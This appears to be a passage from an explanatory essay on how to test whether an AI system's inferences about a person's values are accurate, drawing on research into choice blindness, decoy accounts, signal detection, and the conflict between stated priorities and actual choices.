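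Interest in the subject also made people more inclined to believe. Perceived validity was estimated to be about 1.1 points higher for the most interested participants than for the least interested. The woman probably cares more about her daughter than most participants cared about investing, which could make her easier to convince.

Analytic thinkers did not rate the predictions as clearly less valid either. This is some reason to doubt that a week of reflection would expose a false account, although being a reflective person is different from spending a week on one question. Lee and colleagues' participants also could not check predictions about the future, whereas the woman can compare the line in her notes with what she remembers doing.

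In a more realistic study, people could check a model's claims against their own messages. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, had a language model infer the communication styles of 20 employees of one organisation from 90 days of their chats and meeting transcripts. Participants first rated themselves, then reviewed the model's scores alongside excerpts from their conversations. These were the outcomes of 411 reviews, each covering one aspect of a person's style:

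| Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Participant agreed with the model from the start | 141 |
| Participant rejected the model's score | 142 |
| Participant settled on a score in between | 42 |
| Participant adopted the model's score | 31 |
| No clear decision | 55 |

Participants were clearly willing to say no. Shang and colleagues believe many of the changes corrected mistakes in people's self-ratings, and some probably did. One participant had said they didn't often make other people laugh, then read examples of themselves doing it.

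But the model tended to overrate desirable qualities. Its scores for how precisely people communicate were 1.69 points higher than their own on a five-point scale, so accepting its correction often meant thinking better of themselves. The study had no decoys, so it can't show how many participants would also have changed their ratings to match a false score supported by well-chosen excerpts.

The study accidentally included something close to a decoy. When the model found no examples of a behaviour, it gave a default rating, which meant that the person didn't behave that way. Two participants who received the lowest rating for anger this way said that it fitted them. It may well have, but anybody whose messages contained no anger would have received the same rating.

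### Accepting the opposite of one's own answer

Forer's students could honestly accept their sketches because much of what they read was true. In experiments on choice blindness, people accept an account that contradicts something they said or did moments earlier.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the rejected face instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants explained their choice by pointing to features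 that only the rejected face had.

A preference between two strangers' faces matters little to most people. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same approach with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

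The statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued over a second version. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off the page. When they turned back to the first page, their ratings were beside statements that now meant the opposite. For example, "forbidden" had been replaced by "permitted". The experimenter asked them to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and to explain their ratings.

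Participants immediately noticed about a third of the reversed principles and almost half of the reversed issues. Even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong, they caught just under half of all the reversals. Overall, 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

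These people may have had no firm opinion to begin with. In support of this, participants were more likely to notice a reversal the more strongly they had agreed or disagreed with the statement. But they still missed 31.4% of the reversals of statements they had rated 1 or 9, and participants who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice reversals than the rest. Being politically active did seem to help people notice reversed news issues, so someone who has thought a lot about a particular subject may be harder to fool about it.

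Inattention also explains some of the misses, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a long sentence. But participants had read the statements aloud, and the experimenter then repeated each position back to them as a question. Independent raters who read transcripts of participants' arguments, without knowing the original answers, generally placed their views near the reversed rating. Participants had therefore understood the new statements well enough to defend them.

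Participants might also have noticed the change and been too polite to mention it. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment ruled this out, but a newer experiment suggests that it can happen. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to choose the better of two chatbot replies, and then sometimes showed them the other reply as the one they had picked. The workers reported only 9% of the 200 swaps, but 40% of them showed some awareness of the switching. Nine workers described the switching in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had not objected to any swap. Some workers also justified their choice with reasons that fitted the reply they had actually chosen.

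Silence is therefore weak evidence of belief, particularly when people are paid to get through a task. An assistant's users may also let errors pass without believing them. If the woman leaves a wrong line in her notes, she may have accepted it, or she may have noticed the mistake and decided it wasn't worth correcting after a late shift.

In one way, a false answer was harder to detect in these experiments than it would be in an endorsement test. It appeared to be the participant's own, and people have little reason to question their own ticks on a form, whereas the woman would know that the line in the notes came from a system. However, the participants had given an explicit answer to compare with the false one, and she has never told anyone how she ranks family and advancement. A system that introduced the line with "You told me that..." would create both difficulties.

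People can also wrongly reject an account. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people in a laboratory task very confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when they had reached them through an incorrect action. So even a confident rejection doesn't prove that an account is false.

### Measuring acceptance against a decoy

A tester who shows people both inferred accounts and decoys can separate how well they tell the two apart from how readily they say yes. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made under uncertainty, each account produces some feeling of fit, and the person accepts the account if that feeling is strong enough. D-prime is the difference between the average feeling for inferred accounts and for decoys, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 if people can't tell them apart.

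To calculate it, the tester converts each acceptance rate into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. Suppose 80% of workers accept the inferred account and 60% accept the decoy:

d-prime = z(0.80) − z(0.60) = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59

A d-prime of 0.59 is a modest difference. It implies that about 66% of workers would choose the inferred account if they saw both accounts side by side and had to pick one, compared with 50% if they guessed. The calculation assumes that the feelings of fit follow a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of account.

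The same figures are also consistent with 60 of every 100 workers accepting any account they are shown. Their agreement would then be no evidence of how well the system works, and only 20 of the other 40 would have accepted the inferred account. A company reporting 80% acceptance might therefore have satisfied only half of the workers capable of rejecting an account.

| Accept the inferred account | Accept the decoy | d-prime |
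|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.59 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
| 80% | 5% | 2.49 |

The system in the third row has the lowest acceptance rate but a higher d-prime than the first two. The last row could describe the same system as the first, tested against a much weaker decoy. If the decoy lists religious tradition as the top value of workers who have never mentioned religion, almost nobody will accept it, and the system will look excellent.

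A good decoy therefore has to be as flattering and as specific as the inferred account. Reversing the line would give "Advancement matters more to her than being present for family", which many mothers would reject whether or not it was true. A decoy such as "Keeping promises to friends matters more to her than earning extra money" is fairer because it also ranks two values and puts her in a good light. Before the test, the tester can ask people who know none of the workers to rate how flattering and how specific each account is, then pair accounts with similar ratings.

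The simplest decoys are accounts the system wrote for other workers, which will have the same style. The tester should remove personal details first, because if an account mentions a son, the woman could reject it without considering the values in it. Some decoys will happen to be true of the person who reads them, which raises the acceptance rate for decoys and makes the system look worse than it is.

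Workers should not know which account is which, or that any of them came from an AI. Telling them that some of the accounts describe other people would make it easier for them to reject one. If they can reword an account, the tester should decide beforehand which changes count as rejection. If the woman changes "more than advancement" to "as much as advancement", she has rejected the ranking, even if the app records that she kept the note with a small edit.

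The test needs a reasonable number of people. If 100 workers saw the inferred account and another 100 saw the decoy, a measured d-prime of 0.59 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 1.0. With 20 in each group, the range would be from below zero to about 1.4, so the tester couldn't say whether workers could tell the accounts apart at all.

### When showing a value changes it

An account of someone's values can also become true because the person has read it, so a tester who only wants to measure values may change them by accident. Decoys don't solve this problem. The psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to cause such changes deliberately. In his self-confrontation method, people ranked a list of values and then received feedback designed to make them dissatisfied with their ranking.

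Even feedback with no basis can affect how people describe themselves. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1974 experiment in which people read an astrological profile that portrayed them as high or low in dominance and in liking for change, then answered questions from a personality inventory. People told they were high in these qualities rated themselves significantly higher than people told they were low. Dickson and Kelly point out that it is unclear whether anyone's behaviour changed.

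Choice blindness can have similar after-effects. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that within seconds of a swap, people can come to like the option they had turned down more than they did before. Wu cites research in which secretly reversing people's political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. But people may not vote as they intend, and a change measured within seconds may not last until the woman's employer offers her a job.

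If an account does change people, it biases both the endorsement test and the later-choice test. Suppose the woman reads that family matters more to her than advancement, likes the idea, and repeats it when a tester asks her a month later. When she is offered the supervisor's post, she thinks of herself as someone who puts family first and turns it down. The inferred value passes both tests and the results seem to support each other, but reading the account may have caused both.

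Her new priority could still be genuine. Someone who has never thought about the question might welcome a sentence that helps her decide, and on the reflective endorsement view, a value she adopts this way can be as much hers as any other. But her adopting it isn't evidence that the sentence was accurate when the system wrote it.

Waiting a month before asking for her answer gives the pleasure of reading something kind about herself time to fade, but it also gives the line more time to influence her. The participant in the chatbot study who gave up his own answer after reading the model's reasoning might later have returned to his original answer or become surer of the new one.

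The best remedy is to have a group who never see the inference. Suppose the system infers "family before advancement" for 200 workers, and a tester randomly chooses 100 of them to see it. Over the next year, the employer offers all 200 a supervisor's post, along with many other workers for whom the system inferred something else. These are invented results:

| Group | Refused the post |
|---|---|
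| "Family first" inferred and shown | 55% |
| "Family first" inferred but never shown | 40% |
| Other workers, shown nothing | 35% |

A company that had shown everyone its inferences would compare 55% with 35% and claim a 20-point success. Judging by the group who never saw the line, 15 of those points probably came from showing it and only 5 from knowing something about the workers. With 100 people in the group, those 5 points could easily be due to chance.

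Both groups need to use the same chatbot for the same length of time. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of people who repeatedly asked an AI model for relationship advice, compared personalised models with an ordinary one. Many of the effects on participants appeared in every group, including the one that used the ordinary model. If the tester compared workers who had seen the line with workers who had never used the chatbot, a change caused by a month of conversation could look like an effect of the line. The system must also keep the line out of its advice to the group who never see it.

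Once the people in this group have made their choices, the tester can show each of them the inferred account and a decoy for the first time, unlabelled and in random order, and ask for their views. Seeing the account can't have affected the later-choice result. The choice could still affect the endorsement result, though, because a worker who has just turned down a promotion has a new reason to say that her family comes first.

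## When choice and endorsement disagree

Once the woman has decided about the supervisor's post and given her considered view of the line in the notes, a tester who has recorded both will have one of four results:

| Result | The post | "Family before advancement" | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts and endorsed | Refuses | Accepts | The line is right, or reading it changed her |
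| Predicts only | Refuses | Rejects | Habit, compulsion or denial |
| Endorsed only | Takes | Accepts | Aspiration, obstacles or flattery |
| Neither | Takes | Rejects | The line is wrong, or both tests went badly |

If the line predicts her choice but she doesn't endorse it, she may have refused out of habit, because she has always left promotions to other people. Or she may want the post but panic at the thought of giving orders to colleagues, which is closer to compulsion. In both cases the system predicted her decision correctly but got her reasons wrong. She may also be in denial. If she does put her daughter first but dislikes thinking of herself as someone who gave up on a career, the line is right and her answer is wrong.

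A tester can look for signs of each. A habit should weaken if the manager asks every worker for a yes or no, because the worker then has to think about it. If panic is stopping her, she might be glad to let a friend hand in the application. If she is in denial, neither change should make much difference, and her sister may describe her priorities more accurately than she does.

If she endorses the line but doesn't choose in keeping with it, it may describe what she aspires to. Or an obstacle may have kept her from acting on it, for example if the company was about to cut her present job and the post was the only other work on offer. She may also have endorsed the line because it flattered her, in which case she would probably have accepted an equally flattering decoy. To test for aspiration, the tester can check whether she goes home early on evenings when she would give up nothing by leaving.

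The two mixed results are not equally bad news for the system. Suppose that a worker for whom the line is true has an 80% chance of refusing the post and an 80% chance of accepting the line. If the line is false, she still has a 40% chance of refusing and a 60% chance of accepting, because people refuse jobs for many reasons and accept many false accounts. If the two tests go wrong independently, multiplying these invented figures gives the chance of each result:

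| Result | If the line is true | If the line is false |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts and endorsed | 64% | 24% |
| Predicts only | 16% | 16% |
| Endorsed only | 16% | 36% |
| Neither | 4% | 24% |

Test error alone would give almost a third of true lines a mixed result. "Predicts only" is equally likely for true and false lines, so it doesn't help the tester tell them apart, while "endorsed only" is more than twice as likely for a false line. If workers accepted false lines only 20% of the time, "predicts only" would be twice as likely for a false line (32% against 16%), and "endorsed only" would be slightly more likely for a true one (16% against 12%). So a tester can't interpret a disagreement without knowing how often each test passes a false line.

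### Letting people settle the conflict

Another approach is to show people the conflict and let them decide which side to change. Economists have done this with principles of consistent choice, not with values. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, first read general rules for choosing between lotteries. For each rule, they said whether they wanted their choices made by the rule or preferred to choose for themselves. The experimenters might apply the rule to a real lottery and pay them the result, which gave them a reason to answer carefully.

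Under one rule, if you pick an option from a set of three, you should still pick it when one of the others is removed. Under another, transitivity, if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C.

Participants then made 33 lottery choices, many taken from earlier studies in which people had broken the rules. Finally, they saw each case where their choices broke a rule they had approved. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or change nothing.

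About 85% of participants approved each rule, but approving a rule didn't make them more likely to follow it. People who had approved a rule broke it 30% of the time, and people who hadn't broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The last stage produced 468 clashes, which participants resolved as follows:

| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both as they were |
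|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Removing an option shouldn't matter | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Never pick a plainly worse lottery | 29% | 21% | 49% |

When people changed only the principle or only the choice, they usually changed the choice to fit the principle. This partly supports trusting endorsement over behaviour, at least when the person can see both. But people left more than a third of the clashes unresolved. Tiredness may explain some of these. In a version where choosing for oneself cost $1, participants left 33% of clashes unresolved at their first opportunity and 65% at their last.

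Participants may have deferred to the experimenter, who had presented the rules. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". Only about 11% of participants approved these, so participants weren't agreeing with everything. When participants broke an opposite rule they had approved, they changed their choices to fit it in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%.

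A follow-up with 500 people online was less reassuring. It used only the independence rule, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shouldn't change which one you prefer. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of clashes, but they also changed them to fit the opposite rule in 31% of clashes. Only 25% of people had approved the opposite rule, compared with 75% for the independence rule, and those who approved the opposite may have been paying less attention. Still, the result shows that people can revise their choices to fit a principle that makes no sense.

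People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were about as likely to drop the independence rule as to change their choices. Those who scored below average changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% versus 17%). If people who think harder are more willing to reject a principle they once approved, a revision made in a few seconds is poor evidence of reflective endorsement.

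Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed 596 Cornell students inconsistencies in their hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students made the same choice several times in different forms. One form showed a 50% chance of reaching a second 50% chance, and another showed the equivalent 25% chance directly. When a student's answers differed, the researchers displayed both on screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently or whether the choices should be the same. Unlike the Ohio students, these students didn't have to approve a principle beforehand.

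The researchers report most results for the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. These students made 46.0% of their inconsistent pairs consistent. As a placebo, they were also shown pairs that were already consistent, and they changed only 1.9% of them. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%.

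The placebo shows that students didn't change answers just because someone asked them to reconsider. It is weaker evidence against deference, because the screen showed whether their two answers matched. A student who wanted to look sensible would have known which pairs to fix. Only about 1% of those who revised said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, but people who defer may not realise it or may not want to admit it.

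Students who were asked why they had revised said in 45.7% of cases that their first choice had been a mistake, and in another 38.4% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both answers as support for the principles, but the second also fits the view that people construct some preferences while being questioned.

If reconsidering had brought out settled preferences, the students' final choices should have matched across the two sessions much more often than their first choices did. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, the match rate was 72.5% for first choices and 77.7% for final choices. This improvement was smaller than the fall in inconsistencies within the sessions, so some of the revising may have made students' answers more consistent with one another without revealing a lasting preference.

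Reconsideration also didn't reduce violations of the principle that having turned down a safe option earlier shouldn't affect a later choice. Students broke it 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. They may have had a reason, since a worker who gave up a steady office job for the warehouse may well feel differently about a risky promotion than someone who never had that alternative.

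### Whether the display gives the choice a fair hearing

A person is more likely to call a choice a mistake if nothing on the screen shows why they might have made it. With this in mind, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues redesigned the Ohio experiment in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026). They left out the nonsensical rules, which might have made the sensible ones look better, and called each rule a "choice assistant". Participants also reviewed all their choices under a rule together, whether or not they had broken the rule.

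People might have a reason to choose the "wrong" lottery in these pairs. In one pair, both lotteries offered a 20% chance of €30, but the first also offered a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first was slightly better. However, the same random number decided both payouts, and for one-fifth of the numbers the first lottery paid nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who would hate to miss out on €30 that way could sensibly choose the second.

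The 237 participants each dealt with four rules, giving 948 cases. In 59% of cases, the participant never broke the rule. In about a quarter, the participant clearly broke it. About 70% of these violations were intentional, meaning that the participant kept breaking the rule and didn't endorse it at the end. The rest were mistakes, in which the participant corrected the choices and endorsed the rule.

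These figures partly answer a different question from the Ohio results, which they seem to contradict. Herweg and colleagues counted people who had never approved the rule and so had no conflict between principle and choice to resolve. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave a chance to revise only to people who had approved it. The Ohio sample is therefore the closer comparison for someone who endorses "family before advancement" and takes the post anyway, though the Bonn experiment gives good reason to think the Ohio study's display favoured the principle.

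The Ohio result also varies by rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a replication with 451 people that focused on the rule about removing an option. They found that people saw violations of that rule and of transitivity as mistakes, but found no evidence of this for the other four rules. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of more complex rules even when someone points them out.

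A statement about values is easier to read than a rule about mixed lotteries, but it can be just as hard to judge how it applies to a particular evening. If a tester shows the woman "family before advancement" beside a list of her overtime shifts, she will probably feel accused and promise to do better. If the list also shows the weeks when the rent was due, she can see why she took those shifts and may decide that nothing needs correcting.

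### When people use more than they want

The same conflict occurs in everyday phone use. Suppose that on evenings at home, the woman watches short videos for an hour while her daughter is in the next room. A system that inferred from this that she prefers videos to her daughter's company would predict her behavior tomorrow evening well, but she would be horrified to read that inference.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested whether heavy social media use reflects what people want. In a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, one intervention temporarily paid people to use social media less, and the other let them set limits on their future screen time.

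Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that some of the earlier use was habit. The limits also cut use substantially. Someone who is content with an hour of videos has little reason to restrict tomorrow's hour, so choosing a limit and keeping to it suggests a self-control problem. According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, both interventions brought people's screen time closer to the amount they had called ideal, and participants reported being less likely to lose sleep.

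Using an economic model fitted to the experiment, the researchers attribute about a third of social media use to self-control problems, though this estimate depends on the model's assumptions. It leaves about two-thirds of use unexplained by self-control problems, so it would be wrong to dismiss the behaviour altogether and believe only people's complaints about it. People were also partly unaware of their self-control problems, so asking them would not have revealed the whole difference.

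Setting a limit is a choice that can require a person to give something up, so it gives people who distrust mere words a way to take endorsement seriously. For example, the woman could ask her manager not to offer her overtime on match days. If she makes that request in a calm week and doesn't withdraw it when money is short, there is more reason to take her acceptance of the line in the notes seriously.

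Ranking posts by what users click on can also produce a feed that differs from what they say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with showing the newest posts first. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking selected.

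The researchers also explored ranking posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content but may also have shown users more posts that agreed with their existing views. So a system that follows endorsement may give people what they approve of without making them better informed. This counts against the system only if they also want to hear from people who disagree with them.

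### When more use is a sign of value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) is about platforms that optimise engagement for users with inconsistent preferences. A simple two-system model, with invented numbers, illustrates why such a platform can go wrong even if the people running it want to please its users.

The woman opens an app and watches one video. Then, with probability *p*, an impulse carries her straight on to the next. Otherwise she stops to think, and continues only if another video is worth more to her than the same few minutes with her daughter. Suppose each video is worth 1 and the minutes with her daughter are worth 2. Every video then leaves her worse off by 1, and she stops as soon as she thinks about it. The number of videos she watches on average is:

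1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.8, she watches five. If the company makes the videos harder to resist and *p* rises to 0.9, she watches ten, and her loss doubles. Now suppose that the company instead offers videos worth 3 to her, such as lessons for a qualification she wants, and removes the temptation so that she decides about each one deliberately. She watches ten and then has had enough:

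| App | Chance of impulse | Worth of each video | Videos watched | Gain over time with her daughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 1 | 5 | −5 |
| More tempting | 0.9 | 1 | 10 | −10 |
| More worthwhile | 0 | 3 | 10 | +10 |

Her use doubles in both cases, so the company can't tell from the number of videos whether it has helped her. More use is a sign of value if she would also continue after thinking about it, but not if she continues only on impulse. The company could find out by making the app pause after each video and ask whether she wants another. If the pause always made her think, her use of the tempting app would fall from ten videos to one, while her use of the worthwhile app would stay at ten.

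Extra temptation can also eventually reduce use. Suppose the original app also brings messages from her sister, worth 7 an evening. She gains 2 overall (7 − 5) and keeps the app. With the more tempting version she loses 3 (7 − 10), so if she foresees this, she deletes it. Someone studying only her behaviour would see her use double and then drop to nothing. Watching ten videos one night and deleting the app the next day are both choices, but the deletion is better evidence of what she values.

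### Asking the people whose answers conflict

A tester can also respond to a disagreement by asking a question. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) proposes doing this during a participatory process. It estimates participants' priorities among values and addresses inconsistencies between their choices and the motivations they give. The researchers also tried the strategy in active learning, where a model selects the most useful examples to learn about next, and compared it with traditional selection methods.

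A simple version of the idea could work at the distribution centre. Each time workers accept or refuse a shift, they write a sentence saying why. The system ranks family, money and advancement for each worker twice, once from the choices and once from the reasons. It then counts the pairs of values that the two rankings put in opposite orders, from none to three. The tester speaks first to the workers with the highest counts.

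The woman might rank money first, family second and advancement third in her choices, but put family ahead of money in her reasons, which reverses one of the three pairs. A colleague whose choices put advancement first and family last, and whose reasons give the opposite order, has all three pairs reversed and would come before her in the queue.

Questioning only the workers whose rankings conflict saves questions if the system tends to be wrong about those workers more often than about the rest. Suppose it has misjudged 15 of the 30 workers whose rankings conflict and 7 of the 70 whose rankings agree. In 20 conversations, a tester would find about four mistakes by choosing workers at random and about ten by choosing among the 30. But talking only to those 30 would never reveal the other seven mistakes, in which a worker's choices and reasons agree but are both misleading. A few conversations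 with workers whose rankings agree would help find these mistakes, and would also provide the sort of placebo that the Cornell study used.

The question must not assume whether the woman's stated priorities or her choices are mistaken. "You say family comes first, so why do you keep taking overtime?" invites an apology. A better version would show her the shifts and her reasons for taking them together, then let her change her stated priorities, say that she would choose differently now, do both, or leave them as they are. She may answer that she would refuse the shifts if the rent were lower. In that case the tester has found an obstacle, and the system should record that condition rather than simply move family to the top of the list.

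### What the inference is for

Evidence can settle many of these disagreements. Promising that nobody will lose their job for refusing can show whether people complied out of fear. Including decoy values can show whether people endorse a value because it flatters them, and a pause before each decision can show whether they were choosing out of habit. Researchers can run these tests without first deciding whether choice or endorsement is the true standard.

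Some conflicts will remain even when she knows the facts and nothing is forcing her. She might still say that family should come first, take the post anyway, and decline to change her answer or her choice. More than a third of the clashes in the Ohio experiment ended this way. A tester could call her answer an aspiration or her choice a lapse, but the same evidence fits both descriptions. What a system should do then depends on the purpose for which it inferred her values.

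When choice and endorsement disagree, a forecaster should go by later choices. A manager planning next month's rota needs to know who will come in, and a worker's past shifts may be enough to predict that. Whether the worker endorses those choices matters only if knowing it improves the forecast. This holds even when the behaviour is compulsive, although a manager who used the forecast to offer overtime to the people least able to refuse it would be exploiting them.

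An assistant advising her should consider both her choices and what she endorses on reflection. If it considers only her choices, it will help her do more of what she already does, including things she is trying to stop. Relying only on what she endorses may lead it to tell her to give up shifts she needs to pay the rent. When she asks about the supervisor's post, it can tell her that her recent choices conflict with her stated priority, ask what she makes of that, and leave her to resolve the conflict.

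Acting on her behalf requires more, because she could miss an evening or lose pay if the assistant is wrong. Suppose it answers shift offers automatically. If she has said she wants to stop working overtime, it doesn't have permission to keep accepting it just because she did in the past. Nor does it have permission to refuse paid work just because she agreed with a sentence about family. She would have to approve a specific rule, such as "refuse anything on a match day unless I'm behind with the rent", after seeing which of last month's shifts the rule would have turned down.

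Even then she may change her mind. The Ohio participants had agreed to let the rules choose for them, but when they saw what the rules implied, they often kept their own choices instead. An assistant that enforced her rule without telling her would take away her chance to reconsider it. The assistant could refuse a match-day shift and let her know, since she can still reclaim the shift by the morning. The supervisor's post might not come up again for years, so the assistant should ask her before answering.
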